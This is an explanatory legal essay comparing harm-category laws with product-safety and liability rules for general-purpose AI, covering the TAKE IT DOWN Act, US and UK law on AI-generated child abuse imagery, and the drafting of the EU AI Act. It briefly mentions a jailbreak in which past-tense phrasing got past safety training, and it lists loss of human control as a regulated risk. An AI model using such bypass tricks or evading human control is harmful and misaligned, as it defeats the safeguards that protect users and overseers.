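# Harm-category rules and product-liability rules for general-purpose AI models

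## Two ways to write rules for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many other systems. The same model may answer questions in a chat window, write computer code and handle a bank's customer complaints. Legislators have two main ways to write rules that limit the harm from such models. A harm-category rule names a specific harm or kind of content and forbids people to cause, make or share it, whatever technology they use. A product rule places duties on a product and its maker that do not depend on any one named harm. The difference matters more for these models than for most goods because nobody knows all their capabilities and uses when they are released. A harm-category rule covers only harms that somebody has already named, and a product rule requires some idea of what the product is for.

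Suppose a company sells a chatbot as an assistant that drafts letters, helps with homework and retouches any photograph a user uploads. One user uploads a picture of a colleague, tells the chatbot to undress her and posts the result online. Another user, sixteen years old and already depressed, talks to the chatbot every night for months, gets worse and ends up in hospital.

A harm-category rule applies to the person who does the harm, such as someone who posts a fake intimate image. The clearest American example is Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which makes it a crime to use an online service to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person. The Act defines a forgery as an intimate image, made with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the victim is an adult, the prosecutor must also prove that the victim did not consent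 and had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The penalty is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. If the victim is under 18, the maximum prison term is three years, and the prosecutor must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or a sexual motive.

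The act hardly covers the chatbot's maker. The offence is publishing, so a user who makes the picture and keeps it to himself has not committed it, and a company does not knowingly publish a picture merely by supplying the software that drew it. Congress also requires platforms that carry such pictures to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces that requirement. The act does nothing for the sixteen-year-old, since nobody published a picture.

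A product rule starts from the chatbot itself, and it comes in two forms. The first is a conformity rule, which applies before and during sale and requires the maker to assess risks, test, document and meet set requirements. One example is the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer goods that more specific laws do not. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) count chatbots among those goods. The maker must analyse the risks before the first sale, record the analysis in a technical file and keep it for ten years. The product must be safe under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, and safety includes mental health. The Commission gives depression, anxiety and poor sleep as examples of harms a design should not cause, so the maker should analyse the risks of the teenager's nights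 with the chatbot before the first sale.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the regulation and do not have to prove an injury. Much of the burden lies on the maker, which has to show how it dealt with each risk. A maker that followed published European standards does not have to show this, because the law presumes its product safe. Member states can fine a maker that neglects these duties. A maker that learns after the sale that its product is dangerous must act immediately, for instance by warning consumers, stopping sales or recalling the product.

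A liability rule requires a maker to compensate people after its defective product has harmed them. Only the injured enforce it, and they have to sue to do so. The EU's new version is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It treats software and AI systems as products. It also keeps the old no-fault principle, so the claimant has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between the two, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect or than the law requires. If the claimant wins, the maker has to pay her, but it does not have to withdraw the product and nobody faces prison.

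The hospitalised teenager's case fits this rule well, because the directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. The case of the colleague in the picture probably does not, because an invasion of privacy does not trigger liability by itself. Unless the episode made her ill, she would have to rely on other law. US state courts have a comparable system, where claims about software usually allege a design defect, meaning a flaw in the product's design rather than a fault in one unit or a missing warning. Courts use more than one test for design defects.

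Some of the newest laws combine the two approaches. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation adopted in July 2026, forbids companies to put on the market AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban, which takes effect on 2 December 2026, is a harm-category rule because it names the harm. But if the maker did not design the system for that purpose, the ban applies only if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the maker has no adequate safeguards against them. These conditions use the terms of product law, and they mean the ban can apply to the maker of the image-editing chatbot.

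### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Product law relies heavily on two ideas, intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Intended purpose is the use that the maker specifies for a product. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the evidence for intended purpose is what the provider (the party that puts an AI system or model on the market) wrote in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but should have expected from ordinary human behaviour.

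For example, the maker of a kitchen knife intends it for cutting food, but should expect people to open parcels and prise lids off jars with it, and a child to take it out of a drawer now and then. If the handle snaps while somebody is opening a parcel, it is a poor defence that the knife was meant for food. The maker doesn't need to explain that the blade is sharp, and the European Commission uses knives as its example of a product whose risks consumers know too well to need instructions. Everyone also knows that stabbings happen, but people don't call a knife defective because it can kill. Under the European Union's directive, foreseeable use includes misuse only if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the way children behave. Other misuse is left to criminal law, whose prohibitions on assault and murder are very old harm-category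 rules.

A regulator approves a drug for stated conditions, but a doctor may lawfully prescribe it for another. The maker did not intend this off-label use, but it would be odd to call it misuse. Guidance from ÚNMZ, the Czech standards office, also mentions uses that go beyond the manufacturer's information but cannot count as misuse. For drugs, this gap between intended use and misuse is tolerable, largely because a doctor decides what the patient takes and is responsible for that decision.

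Nearly every use of a general-purpose chatbot is like off-label use of a drug, but with no doctor involved. If the maker states the purpose broadly, as helping with any lawful task, almost every use falls within it, and a regulator can't use it to decide which risks to check. If the maker states the purpose narrowly and bans everything risky in its terms of use, the stated purpose diverges from what people do. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of a company whose staff screen job applications with Microsoft's Copilot although Microsoft has forbidden that use. Under the AI Act, the company could become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without noticing. A lawyer quoted in the article calls such provisions a "massive time bomb".

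A different problem with foreseeable misuse is that whether a misuse counts as foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. It is obvious that somebody will ask an image editor for nudes, but much harder to guess which wording will get past the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, concluded that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model will fail. In one of its examples, users could get round some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Foreseeability also changes over time, because a trick that nobody had thought of on release day becomes foreseeable once somebody publishes it, while the company is still running the software.

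These difficulties lead some scholars to doubt that the model is the right thing to regulate. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) compare general-purpose models with tools built for one job, such as ranking loan applicants. An evaluator of a loan tool knows what the tool should do and what sort of data it will receive, and can expect a second evaluator to get the same result. An evaluator of a general-purpose model has none of these advantages. The model's uses share little except technical features, such as the amount of computing power used in training, so a rule written for all of them must rely on those features, which are poor proxies for harm. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang, Selbst and colleagues recommend that regulators mostly target uses and consequences, and keep technical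 thresholds for severe risks that other rules cannot practically address.

Wang and colleagues also explain why courts may hesitate. Foreseeability limits legal liability nearly everywhere, and courts have generally been reluctant to blame the maker of a product with many lawful uses for what a customer does with it. Telephone and computer makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone or research on laptops.

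The comparison with a telephone is limited because a telephone only carries the caller's words, while a chatbot composes the reply or generates the picture, and its maker can later change how it behaves. Wang and colleagues do not want to exempt developers either, partly because developers keep control over the systems they release. The European Union's legislators went further in the preamble to their directive, saying that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. On that view, the maker chose to build a product without a fixed purpose and cannot use that as an excuse.

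### Three senses of "unforeseen"

People call the harms of AI "unforeseen" in at least three senses, and a rule that copes with one may fail at another.

An unforeseen capability is something a model can do, or does, that its maker had not identified at release and the legislature had not identified when it wrote the rule. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Conformity rules are weak here because a maker cannot document a risk that its tests do not show. A liability rule is more likely to cover such a capability because courts apply it after the harm has occurred. However, the European Union's directive contains a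 development-risk defence, under which the maker is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A harm-category rule applies only if the resulting harm is already on its list, regardless of how the model caused it.

Sometimes a familiar capability is put to a new use. An image editor that swaps a jacket for a dress in a shop's catalogue can also make a fake nude of a classmate. Everyone involved knew the software could alter clothing in photographs, but they missed, or preferred not to think about, who would use it on whom. This is the kind of case where a rule against the resulting picture works best and a rule that sorts products by intended purpose works worst.

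The remaining sense concerns scale. Faked nude photographs are much older than AI, but an app that produces one in seconds for any user makes a rare abuse common. The harm is already recognized and may well be illegal. The difficulty is volume, because prosecutors deal with offenders one at a time while the app can serve many users at once. The European Union's legislators gave this as a reason for banning the systems themselves, arguing that such tools "enable abuse at scale".

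All three contribute to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for proof leave people unprotected in the meantime. Harm-category rules tend to involve waiting, though a broadly worded one can cover an incident its drafters did not foresee.

### Two American limits and five questions

Both kinds of rule face two further obstacles in the United States. One is the First Amendment, which forbids government to abridge freedom of speech. Courts are strictest with laws that single out speech by its content, as a harm-category rule about images usually must. Critics raised this objection to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. One of them also complained, in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog, that Congress had passed it with minimal debate.

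Section 230, enacted in 1996, shields online services from liability for content that others supply. A chatbot generates its own replies, so a company that invokes the statute has to argue that someone else supplied the content.

The cases differ in country, technology and kind of victim. The same five questions make them comparable:

1. Did the rule cover the harm before it happened? A law that legislators write after an incident may help the next victim, but it rarely helps the one who prompted it.
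2. Who had to answer for it? It may be the user, the platform, the model's maker, or a deployer, which in the AI Act means a party that uses a system professionally.
3. What had to be proved? A missing safety file is easier to establish than a person's knowledge and intent, or than the cause of a depression.
4. How long did a result take? The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, as Bengio and colleagues observe, while major legislation takes years.
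5. What lawful use did the rule burden? The European Union's ban leaves room for virtual try-on apps and medical imaging, which a cruder rule against nudity would have caught.

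## Child sexual abuse material: an old offence meets image generators

CSAM is the strongest case for harm-category rules, because legislators named and outlawed this harm long before image generators existed, and almost nobody has a lawful use for it. Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 already applied to any "pseudo-photograph", meaning an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. As the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out, people who create, possess or share AI-generated CSAM therefore commit a crime under the old law.

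The American ban has a weaker legal basis. US courts upheld it mainly because making the images involves abusing a child, but a model can generate them with no child present. In August 2026 an appeals court held that, because of this difference, people cannot be prosecuted for keeping some synthetic CSAM at home.

### From *Ferber* to the PROTECT Act

In *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit applied the law to AI images, starting from obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. The Supreme Court set out the present test for obscenity in *Miller v. California* in 1973. Prosecutors must prove that the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work appeals to prurient interest, that it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and that as a whole it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific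 value.

Under *New York v. Ferber* (1982), prosecutors don't have to meet this test for pictures of real children. The defendant had sold an undercover officer two films of young boys. New York's highest court threw out the conviction, partly because the state's statute could also cover medical books and educational material. The Supreme Court reversed and held that the First Amendment does not protect CSAM, even when it isn't obscene. The Court was mostly concerned with harm to children. It reasoned that the film is a permanent record of the abuse, each new copy adds to the harm, and the money from sales is a motive to abuse more children. It also thought the value of such films "exceedingly modest".

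In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court ruled that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscenity in his own home. It made an exception for CSAM in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), reasoning that Ohio was trying to protect the victims by destroying the market, not to control the owner's thoughts.

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image, including a computer-generated one, that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had not limited the ban to obscene images, so the government had to rely on *Ferber*, which concerned images of real children.

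The Court rejected four further arguments from the government. The government said that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, and the Court answered that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults just because children might get hold of it. The government also said the images whet paedophiles' appetites, but the Court thought the connection to any actual crime remote. The government's third argument was that virtual images would sustain the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible, since few pornographers would risk prosecution by abusing children if computer-generated images would suffice. Finally, the government warned that prosecutors would struggle to tell the two kinds apart, and the Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

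The Court did not rule on a neighbouring clause about "morphed" pictures, which are made by altering innocent photographs of real children. It remarked that such pictures affect the interests of real children and so are closer to those in *Ferber*.

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which returned to obscenity law. The act covers a visual depiction "of any kind" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct if the depiction is obscene, and prosecutors need not show that the child exists. Twenty years later it applied to the output of image models without amendment. But because the act relies on obscenity law, it is also subject to that law's limits, including *Stanley*.

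### *United States v. Anderegg*

In October 2023 Meta, Instagram's parent company, reported a user to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The user had apparently sent sexual images of children to a minor and had said in the chat that he made them with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer with a background in AI. According to the government, he had installed the model on his laptop and added components that extended the range of images it could generate. His devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them of children in sexually explicit conduct, according to Quimbee's case summary of *United States v. Anderegg*.

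A grand jury indicted him for producing, distributing, and possessing obscene images of minors, and for transferring obscene matter to a minor under 16. The government concedes that none of the images shows an actual child, so it could not rely on *Ferber* or *Osborne*.

In 2025 the trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession count under *Stanley* and let the other three stand. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal. Prosecutors had argued that federal power over commerce applied because the laptop and the downloaded model had crossed state lines, and that *Stanley* protected only pornography about adults. The judges thought Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. They read the 1969 decision as depending on the place, a private home, rather than the subject of the films.

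The prosecutors' remaining claim was that synthetic images endanger real children, and they defended it with essentially the same four arguments that had failed in 2002. The Supreme Court had said then that the government might succeed if it could show "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. The prosecutors offered no new support, and when the judges looked at some of the research themselves, they found it inconclusive. A future prosecutor with better evidence could get a different result.

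Two of the three judges added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They were most troubled by the difficulty of telling real from synthetic images, which Justice Thomas had anticipated in 2002. He wrote that if technology made it impossible to prove that a picture showed a real child, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images too. The judges noted that, according to some experts, technology may have reached that point.

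The child-protection group PACT makes a different objection in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, arguing that models such as Stable Diffusion learn from existing images, so their output depends on those images. This argument is weak against a model whose makers kept abuse images out of the training data, but much stronger against the models that the British factsheet describes, which offenders train on large collections of abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child. The 2002 decision assumed that virtual images have no intrinsic connection to the abuse of a child, which is false for those models.

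The *Anderegg* ruling is fairly narrow. It concerns obscene images of children who do not exist, kept at home, and it leaves in place the counts for producing, distributing and transferring them. The result is still odd, because the production count covers much of the conduct that the government may not punish as possession. The owner of an obscene film in 1969 had probably bought it from somebody, whereas Anderegg allegedly made his images on the laptop where he kept them.

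Courts elsewhere have been readier to uphold the statute. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children are real or fictional. In 2019 it had rejected a challenge to the possession clause on its face. Neither decision squarely contradicts *Anderegg*, because *Seaton* concerned receiving images rather than keeping them at home, and the 2019 case did not concern the clause's application to a particular defendant. In March, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear his case (Hall and Carpenter 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). In November, Calvert argued in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) that *Anderegg* shows why the justices need to clarify the law.

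### The TAKE IT DOWN Act in use

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's ban on publishing intimate images without consent took effect when the act became law on 19 May 2025, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP explains. Platforms' 48-hour removal duty began a year later.

The Justice Department believes James Strahler, of Ohio, is the first person convicted under the act. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, and he harassed his victims with calls, texts and online posts. According to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), he created more than 700 images to post on a website devoted to CSAM. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, publishing digital forgeries, and producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, the last of which is the PROTECT Act offence.

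404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Court Watch lists one charge under the new act in the indictment, along with two of cyberstalking and one of producing abuse images. The charge under the new act carries at most three years, so at least twelve of the fifteen must rest on older offences. The act did let prosecutors charge the forged nudes of adults as a separate federal crime, and they got their first conviction within about a year of its passage. The Anderegg prosecution has taken far longer, and the appeal over a single count continued into the third year after Meta's report.

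The Justice Department has also used the act to seize websites. One of them, CFAKE.com, published nude digital forgeries of famous women.

According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the removal duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for content from users. A platform that does not comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) runs a website where victims can report platforms. FTC staff have also sent warning letters to "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into nudes. Staff objected that the services gave people no way to request removal, which is a complaint about hosting. The duty does not require a service to stop producing such pictures, and victims have to find an image before they can ask anyone to take it down. In September the FTC was still explaining to victims, in *How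 to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), what to do when the 48 hours had passed without an answer.

### Britain outlaws the tool

British legislators had a different gap to fill, because the law banned the images but not the specialised models that produced them. Offenders take an off-the-shelf model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of one child, and sometimes sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM and has it removed, came across a web page with links to models made to depict 128 named victims.

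Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSAM, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years. Companies can commit the offence, and so can managers who consent to it or connive at it.

The act is stricter about knowledge than its American counterparts. A US prosecutor has to prove that the defendant acted knowingly, whereas in Britain a person accused of possessing or supplying a generator has to prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. A service that stores a generator for a user commits no offence if it did not know about the generator and removes it promptly after finding out. A separate offence of running or moderating an online service to facilitate child abuse carries up to ten years in prison,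 but section 77 requires proof that the person intended to facilitate the abuse.

The act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The generator offence did not take effect at Royal Assent. The Secretary of State must set its start date, and in late August the official statute database still marked it as prospective. The IWF had found a guide to building such models from offenders' own collections in May 2023. More than three years later, the offence was still not in force, although every party in Parliament abhors the harm it addresses.

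### Counting the images

The best British figures come from the IWF, which CARE's factsheet *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) describes as one of the few organisations licensed to search for CSAM online. The factsheet reports that IWF analysts assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos over 2024 and 2025. Video grew fastest, reaching 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025. The factsheet gives the increase as 26,385%, which implies 13 videos in 2024. The rise is real, but the percentage is so large mainly because the starting number was so small. Of the AI-generated videos, 65% fell into the most severe legal category.

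Another IWF figure looks much smaller. Greenberg writes in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the foundation removed 426 pieces of the material between January and October 2025. That presumably counts something other than single images and videos, so comparing the two figures would be unwise.

NCMEC's CyberTipline receives reports from companies such as Meta about what their users send and store. Its totals therefore depend on how hard companies look, and they can rise because detection improved or because one large company began reporting.

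Neither method reaches images that stay on somebody's own computer. Anderegg's devices alone held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, though not all of them showed abuse. The IWF assessed close to that number in two years.

### The developer of the general model

These laws mainly target offenders and hosts, and they have little effect on a company whose general-purpose model can produce CSAM. An American prosecutor would have to prove that the company knowingly produced, distributed or possessed an obscene image, when it had only released software that can draw almost anything. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publication. The British generator offence comes closest, but it applies to things made or adapted "for use for creating" CSAM, so it depends on purpose, much as product law does, and a general model has no such purpose. The government wrote in its factsheet that the offence "will not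 criminalise AI developers", and in the Lords debate it described its target as fine-tuned models (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

Developers can hardly claim not to know about this misuse. In March 2023 the IWF found a guide, circulating widely on the dark web, that explained how to make CSAM with one mainstream image model. Under a product rule, that discovery would make the misuse foreseeable, and a regulator or court could ask what the developer had done about it. Under the criminal offences, that question does not arise. The question became pressing when users of the chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of real people in the winter of 2025 to 2026, and the bans in Minnesota and the European Union put more of the burden on suppliers of the tools.

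Strict image laws had also made it harder for careful companies to test their models. A developer that wants to know whether its model will produce CSAM has to try to generate some, and it commits an offence if it succeeds. In its *Delegated powers memorandum*, the Home Office (2025) conceded that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested for CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. They could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. In this case, the harm-category rule did burden a lawful and valuable use.

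The Crime and Policing Act deals with this through a testing defence, under which the Secretary of State may make regulations that let authorised organisations test models without committing the offences. The memorandum provides for conditions on the testers, fees, and fines for those who break the conditions, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, said the change "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release. The defence does not, however, require any developer to test.

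## How the EU AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it borrowed the method of EU product law, in which a maker's duties depend on what the product is for. Companies were already selling access to large language models, but few people outside the industry used them. Over the next three years, national governments and the European Parliament tried several quite different ways to fit these models, which have no intended purpose, into the law.

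### No purpose, no duties

Under the Commission's text, a system was high-risk if its intended purpose was listed in an annex covering eight sensitive areas, including hiring, credit, education, policing and border control. The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before sale. Providers of most other systems had few duties or none.

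The Commission also listed a few forbidden practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, which worked much like harm-category rules. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) therefore describes the finished Act as a hybrid, mostly about product safety and standards but with some protection of fundamental rights.

A language model that could both draft letters and rank job applicants had no listed purpose, so its maker had no high-risk duties. If a start-up built a recruitment tool on that model, the start-up became the provider of a high-risk system and had to meet all of those duties. It was less able to do so than the model's maker, because it could not check training data it had never seen or retrain the model if it found a bias.

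Slovenia chaired the Council of the EU (the ministers of the member states) in the second half of 2021. Under Article 52a of its draft, the sale or use of general-purpose systems "shall not, by themselves only," bring them under the regulation. Whoever gave such a system a regulated purpose would become its provider. This rule applied the logic of intended purpose consistently and made clear who was responsible, but it also exempted the largest companies in the business.

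France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and took the opposite approach. Its draft applied several of the high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose systems that "may be used as" high-risk systems, so the requirements now depended on a system's possible uses instead of its stated one. Because a chatbot can be put to almost any use, its maker would have had to manage the risks of hiring, policing and exam marking at once, without knowing how any employer, police force or school would set the system up.

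The Czech presidency finished the Council's position, known as the general approach, on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The ministers kept the French trigger but postponed its consequences. According to the Council's press release (*Council of EU*, 2022), certain requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, but "an implementing act would specify how". An implementing act is a secondary rule that the Commission adopts later, in this case after a consultation and an impact assessment, so the governments left the Commission to work out which requirements made sense.

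The Council's text still relied on intended purpose in two ways. It defined a general-purpose system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as answering questions or recognising speech, which made generality itself a kind of intended purpose. It also exempted any provider that excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. Most companies could have met that condition with a paragraph in their terms of use, so the Council required providers to make the exclusion in good faith and denied the exemption to any provider with good reason to think that people would misuse the system anyway. Providers therefore had to consider foreseeable misuse again.

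### Parliament regulates the model itself

By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament had not yet settled its position on the Act, so it could take ChatGPT into account. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted a text with a new Article 28b on "foundation models", which it defined as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks.

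The Council had regulated systems according to what people might do with them, but Parliament put duties on the model before anyone had built it into a system. A provider had to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to document the risks it could not remove. Gstrein and colleagues report that Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, described the aim as a "holistic value chain" approach. If the model's maker dealt with a problem such as language bias early, every later product would benefit.

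This was a better answer to the start-up's problem, because the company that trained the model also had to test it. It was weaker on unforeseen capabilities, because the provider's duty covered only risks that a sensible person would foresee.

Parliament's version also required makers of generative models to build in adequate safeguards against generating content that breaks EU law. This put harm-category rules inside a product rule, since other laws defined the banned content and the duty fell on the maker. Under this clause, a regulator could have asked an image company what it had done to stop its model from producing CSAM. The final Act omitted the clause.

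### Two weeks in November

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and had to reconcile the two texts. In October it suggested a tiered scheme, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. The talks nearly collapsed in November because France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models.

In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the Act should regulate applications. For the models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards (short technical descriptions of what a model can do and how its maker tested it), and at first breaches would bring no sanctions. Critics suspected that the governments took this position because France and Germany had young companies building such models, Mistral in Paris and Aleph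 Alpha in Heidelberg.

The suspicion about protecting national champions may have been fair, but the argument for regulating uses doesn't depend on it. Wang, Selbst and their colleagues, who have no national champion to protect, similarly recommended in 2026 that regulators mostly target uses and consequences. If harm depends on use, a rule for models burdens every developer because of risks that only some users create. But rules on uses work only if the user can see and correct what is wrong, and a firm that rents a model through an online interface usually cannot. The Slovenian draft had already run into this problem.

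Spain responded on 28 November with a compromise, set out in a note to the member states' ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2023). The compromise included the codes that some governments wanted, now called codes of practice, as the usual way to show compliance, but it made the underlying duties binding. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate and document it, give information to companies building on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

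The Spanish text was the frankest of the drafts about unforeseen capabilities. It defined a model with systemic risk as one with high-impact capabilities, "as outputs may not be known and understood" when the developer releases it. The Spanish drafters treated this ignorance as the reason to regulate, whereas ordinary product law treats a maker's ignorance of what its product might do as a gap in the technical file or sometimes as a defence.

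The drafters used two thresholds to decide which models belonged in the upper tier. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and one with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would be presumed to have a significant effect on the market. The Commission could update both thresholds to reflect developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after what Gstrein and colleagues call an unprecedented 36-hour marathon. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

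### The final scheme

The definition agreed in these talks no longer mentions the provider's intent. It depends on a model's "significant generality" and on what the model can competently do. The legislators had moved from purpose to capability between 2022 and 2024, but the high-risk part of the Act still classifies AI by its intended purpose.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release their models under free and open-source licences are largely exempt from the first two duties. Only providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, although Spain had proposed this duty for every provider. The evaluation must include trying to make the model misbehave. These providers must also assess and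 mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The drafters wrote "possible" in that duty, where Parliament had written "reasonably foreseeable", which on paper makes it much broader. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and affects the EU market through the model's reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Foreseeability therefore remains part of the law through this definition. A provider must look for risks it doesn't yet know about, but a lawyer could dispute whether a risk it missed was systemic.

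The negotiators lowered the computing threshold for the upper tier from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform a million billion operations per second would reach the new threshold in about twelve days. The Commission said at the time that this threshold captured the most advanced models then available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. At 10^26, the upper tier might have covered no models at first.

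A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It weighs criteria such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. Spain's figure of 10,000 business users remains as one factor in that judgement. The Commission can change the threshold itself by a delegated act, which is quicker than amending the law.

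The Act gives nobody a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make lawsuits easier but later withdrew it.

### Four named risks and a search for others

The Act gives little detail on how to assess a systemic risk. It leaves that to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and civil society. The code came out on 10 July 2025, two months late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

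That chapter names four risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

This is a harm-category list, though it requires analysis instead of forbidding an outcome. The drafters had difficulty agreeing on it. Their first version, in November 2024, also included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research.

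The experts then added a process for risks that are not on the list. A signatory must list the risks that could arise from its model, using what it knows of the model's capabilities and tendencies, similar models and past incidents, and then decide which of them are systemic. The experts' examples of risks to consider include public mental health, CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. The Code therefore mentioned the harms that caused most of the trouble in 2025 and 2026 before most of it happened, but did not make them mandatory subjects. Part of the testing must also be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour.

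Combining a fixed list of risks with an open-ended search for others seems the most sensible response to unforeseen capabilities that any legislature had produced by 2025. The list guarantees that companies look at the worst known dangers, and the search at least obliges them to look for others. But the search depends on how hard the company looks, and what it finds may work against its own interests, for example by delaying a release. An outsider will struggle to prove that the company should have looked harder, whereas a regulator can ask for the assessment of the four named risks.

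### Does training compute still pick out the right models?

All of this applies only to models in the upper tier, so it matters whether the threshold of 10^25 operations still identifies them well. Legislators chose computing power because it is easy to count and a developer knows the figure before testing the model. Benchmarks are closer to what the law is meant to regulate, but a regulator that relied on them would need test results before it could decide which developers must test their models.

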